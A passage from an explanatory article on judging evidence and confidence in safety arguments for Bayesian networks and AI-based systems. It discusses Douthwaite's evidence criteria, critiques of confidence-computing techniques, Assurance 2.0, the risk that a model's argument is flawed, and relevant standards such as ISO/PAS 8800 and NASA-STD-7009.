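| Independence | How far the items supporting a claim rely on different approaches | Does the expert estimate of 2% come from the same records? |
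| Trustworthiness | How likely the evidence is to be free from errors | Could staff have logged short leaks as false alarms? |
| Replicability | How easily someone else could produce the evidence again | Could another team repeat the count from stored readings? |

According to Douthwaite, developers of Bayesian networks commonly run tests without explaining why they chose them or what the results demonstrate. Asking the five questions reveals these gaps. He expects replicability to be the hardest quality to achieve, because many tests of these systems take place in uncertain conditions that nobody can reproduce exactly.

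Assumptions of independence need particular care, because one fault can undermine several claims. If staff log short leaks as false alarms, the records overstate the false-alarm rate and understate the leak rate. Both errors lower the computed probability of a leak, so they compound. An assessor who checked each row of the argument separately might accept both figures as slightly imprecise and not notice that the errors share a cause.

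The qualities have no scale and no rule for weighing one against another, so an assessor still has to decide whether a highly relevant record with doubtful labels is better than a clean one from another plant.

### Does proof outrank data and judgement?

Douthwaite generally prefers deterministic evidence to statistical evidence, and statistical to qualitative. His ideal is evidence that is both deterministic and direct. Anyone who repeats a proof should get the same result, whereas test results vary and experts can share a bias. He also cites the UK's Defence Standard 00-056, under which explicit, objective evidence is more compelling than appeals to judgement or custom.

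Douthwaite allows exceptions when a proof bears on a claim only indirectly, or needs other evidence to show why the proven property matters. Developers may then give priority to more direct evidence of a lower type. Where expert opinion is the only evidence, as with the river's fish population, he would look for a range of independent opinions, and he asks whether engineers should accept such a variable in the model at all. By contrast, developers of the drug-discovery network can produce plenty of mathematical results but may struggle to say what those results mean for safety.

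The ranking also depends on a classification that is not always clear. Douthwaite lists AIC and BIC under two types, so the same score could rank first or second. Calculating the score is exact arithmetic, but the conclusion that one structure will predict better than another is based on a sample of data, so the score is statistical evidence about the plant.

A more serious problem arises when the model is wrong. In the two-detector network that omits steam, an analyst can prove from the graph that false alarms are independent when there is no leak. The proof concerns only the graph and would succeed whether or not the plant had steam, so this deterministic evidence supports the evacuation rule less directly than it appears to. Counting false double alarms in hourly checks for a month would give far better evidence. If the proof described the real plant, there would be three or more in only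 about 0.3% of months, compared with about 97% of months with steam.

Ranking proof above data is right for some claims about the model. For example, a proof that errors in the table of production costs cannot change the model's leak probability covers every possible error in that table, which no number of trials could do. For a claim about the plant, relevant data should usually rank above a proof that assumes the model is correct. Many safety claims need both. For example, a sensitivity analysis can show how accurate a rate has to be, and a test can show that it is that accurate.

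### Attempts to compute confidence in an argument

After reading a safety argument, an assessor must decide how far to believe it. Since the 1990s researchers have proposed ways to compute this confidence, usually by giving a number to each item of evidence and combining these into a number for the main claim. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques. Five use Bayesian networks and one uses weighted averages. The other six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which assign separate scores to belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

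Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques. They took each technique's own worked example, kept its weights and formulas where possible, and changed the evidence to see whether the answer remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had an example that was not suited to the test.

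One counterexample concerns a system with 21 hazards.

| Version of the argument | Computed support for the claim that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 |
| The evidence for one hazard is almost certainly inadequate | 0.765 |
| The same as the row above, but with 19 of the other hazards combined into one | 0.079 |

Under this technique, the second version is acceptable because the good evidence for 20 hazards hides the bad evidence for one. The argument becomes unacceptable in the third version, even though the system and what is known about it have not changed. The result depends heavily on how finely the analysts happened to divide the hazards.

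In another technique, when an assessor's confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 85% to 0.1%, the resulting confidence that the system is safe falls only from 89.5% to 86.4%. In a third technique, the score for a hazard log depends partly on whether different people wrote and checked it and whether there is information on their competence. The log would get full marks on both criteria even if that information showed that these people were incompetent.

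A fourth technique treats how often failures happen separately from how severe they are, so its result is the same whether a system's worst failures are its rarest or its most common.

These examples do not prove that the techniques are worse than unaided judgement, because a technique could fail in extreme cases and still help most assessors most of the time. Graydon and Holloway accept this possibility but put the burden of proof on the proposers, who had offered very little evidence. Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical test. In one test, 31 master's students judged a few steps of argument, and the researchers used the students' answers both to set the technique's parameters and to assess it. In the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, after which 13 agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral.

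Graydon and Holloway suggest three better tests. Different people who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar results. Different acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results. Systems with higher computed confidence should have fewer accidents. The last test would be the most convincing but the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

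### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose testing the argument's logic before computing any numbers. (They write that all twelve of the earlier techniques can give implausible results, but the count is nine.) They want every step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Any condition that a step needs becomes a separate "side claim" with its own evidence. The first version of the gas-leak argument fails this test because its three claims about rates can all be true when the main claim is false.

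The second requirement is that evidence must distinguish a claim from its opposite. If *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim, one of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby describe is

$$\frac{P(e\mid c)-P(e\mid\text{not }c)}{P(e\mid c)+P(e\mid\text{not }c)}$$

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that makes no difference and negative for evidence against the claim. For the claim that something at the plant sets off both detectors together, a month with three or more false double alarms scores about 0.99 against the alternative that false alarms are independent. The proof of independence scores 0, because the analyst could produce it whichever is true. These scores are therefore a better reason than the types of evidence for ranking the month of counting above the proof. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the measure informally in most cases, with ratings such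 as low, medium and high.

The same question can improve the wording of a claim. In one of their examples, the evidence for a system's reliability is that it "passed *N* tests". Almost any unreliable system would eventually pass *N* tests if nobody counted its failures. The claim needs to be that the system passed *N* tests in succession and had no other failures.

Third, the developers search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. A separate team can also try to build a case that the system is unsafe. At the gas plant, such a team would look for anything that could set off both detectors, and would probably find the steam pipe sooner than colleagues trying to show that the network is sound. A safety case is ready when every known doubt that could change its conclusion has been examined.

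The assessors compute confidence only after this. Bloomfield and Rushby originally multiplied together the confidence levels of the smaller claims, assuming that the claims were independent. With 20 claims at 95% confidence each, this gives only 36%. A more cautious formula adds up the doubts, which here total 100%, leaving zero confidence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either formula for general use. Their new method depends on how the claims are related. If each claim deals with a different part of the problem, the assessors take a weighted average. If several claims deal with the same part in different ways, the combined confidence can be higher than the confidence in any one of them. The assessors then multiply the result by the confidence in any side claim.

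This solves the problem with the incomplete list of hazards. If confidence in the other claims is 90% and confidence that the list is complete is 85%, the combined confidence is 76.5%. If confidence that the list is complete is only 0.1%, the combined confidence is 0.09%, although the assessors should already have rejected such an argument.

The average confidence still depends on how analysts divide the claims. Averaging one claim at 95% and another at 50% gives 72.5%. If the analysts split the first claim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the example contrived, because splitting a test campaign into ten smaller ones would lower the confidence in each part. That is a good answer for test campaigns but a weaker one for hazards, since an analyst can divide one hazard into several without changing the evidence for any of them.

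Bloomfield and Rushby's main defence is that a claim with 50% confidence would never pass the logical review. But the result then depends on a prior human judgement about which claims to accept as true, and the new method does not measure how reliable that judgement is. They support the method with reasoning and examples, and the three tests that Graydon and Holloway proposed would still be worth doing. Bloomfield and Rushby give the number a supporting role, such as comparing two arguments or finding a weak claim that deserves more work, which is safer than using it to decide whether to release a system.

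### When the model's risk is tiny

Confidence in an argument matters most when the argument gives a very low risk. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, for which physicists had argued that the chance of a catastrophe was extremely small. The total risk is

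$$P(\text{accident})=P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{accident}\mid\text{sound})+P(\text{flawed})\,P(\text{accident}\mid\text{flawed})$$

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is seriously flawed, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

$$0.999\times10^{-9}+0.001\times0.001\approx10^{-6}$$

The total risk is about one in a million, or 1,000 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. A refined model that gave one in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw would contribute half of the total risk.

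Bloomfield and Rushby include a formula of the same form, which they call a "chain of confidence" and attribute to International Atomic Energy Agency guidance on software in nuclear plants.

In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's analysis of ACAS X, slower pilot reactions raised the computed risk by a factor of about 30,000. If an analyst assumed instant reactions but there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the slower model was right, the combined risk would be about 31 times the analyst's figure.

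The other two numbers are hard to choose. Nobody can count how often models of this kind are flawed, and a flaw need not make an accident likely, since a machine can be safe even if the proof of its safety contains an error. The risk in the second term is what people would have accepted without the argument, and for a new technology they may disagree about it by many orders of magnitude. The formula therefore gives a reason to distrust a figure of one in a billion, but does not establish that the true risk is one in a million.

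It also shows that testing the real system would help, because tests can limit the risk even if the model is wrong. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support a limit of 1 in 10,000. Using that limit in the second term cuts the total from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10 million. Neither the tests nor the model could have demonstrated such a low risk alone.

### What standards require

Douthwaite found in 2018 that no existing standard dealt adequately with the assurance of Bayesian networks. The newer documents cover AI or simulation models more generally.

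The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), which applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs. It describes properties of AI that developers can use to build a safety claim, and the draft's summary lists data quality, system architecture, verification, validation and the evidence for an assurance argument. ISO says the document focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods. A Bayesian network built from expert opinion therefore falls outside its main focus.

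In February 2026, ISO marked the specification as due for revision. In March, it marked a proposed second part, on general requirements, as abandoned. In June, it began a technical report on applying the specification to automotive cases.

Two more general documents were still in draft in 2025. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to connect AI with functional safety, the subject of IEC 61508, in any industry. SAE and the European body EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, which covers the development and approval of aviation products that use machine learning. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. In earlier guidance, EASA asks developers to show that their data are complete and representative, that the model performs well on new data, and that small changes to an input do not cause unexpected changes in the output.

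Standards for simulation models are more established. ASME V&V 40 (2018) covers computational models that support decisions about medical devices. Developers first define the question and how they will use the model. They then assess risk from the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision, much as in Douthwaite's criticality ranking. This risk determines how much evidence they need. NASA introduced NASA-STD-7009 in 2008, after the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia, and issued Revision B in 2024. Teams using it rate and report the credibility of simulation results under several headings, so that decision-makers can see where the evidence is weak.

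| Document | Judgement and review | Data and tests | Logic and exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument for the system | Data quality and validation | Left largely to the developers' choice of verification methods |
| EASA's guidance | Review of the intended use and the development process | Representative data and performance on new data | Analysis of the model's stability |
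| ASME V&V 40 | Reasons why the evidence applies to the intended use | Comparison with experiments | Checks that the software solves its equations correctly |
| NASA-STD-7009 | The origin of the data and the model's history of use | Comparison with the real system, and estimates of uncertainty | Verification of the software |

All four call for evidence from data, and none accepts a proof about the model as a substitute. They differ more in how they organise the evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 centres on an argument, while ASME V&V 40 and NASA-STD-7009 grade the evidence under separate headings. For the gas-leak network, the headings would prompt the engineers to check where each rate came from and whether it matched observations. The headings would be less likely to reveal that three acceptable rates can together give the wrong decision, because that fault lies in how the argument combines them.
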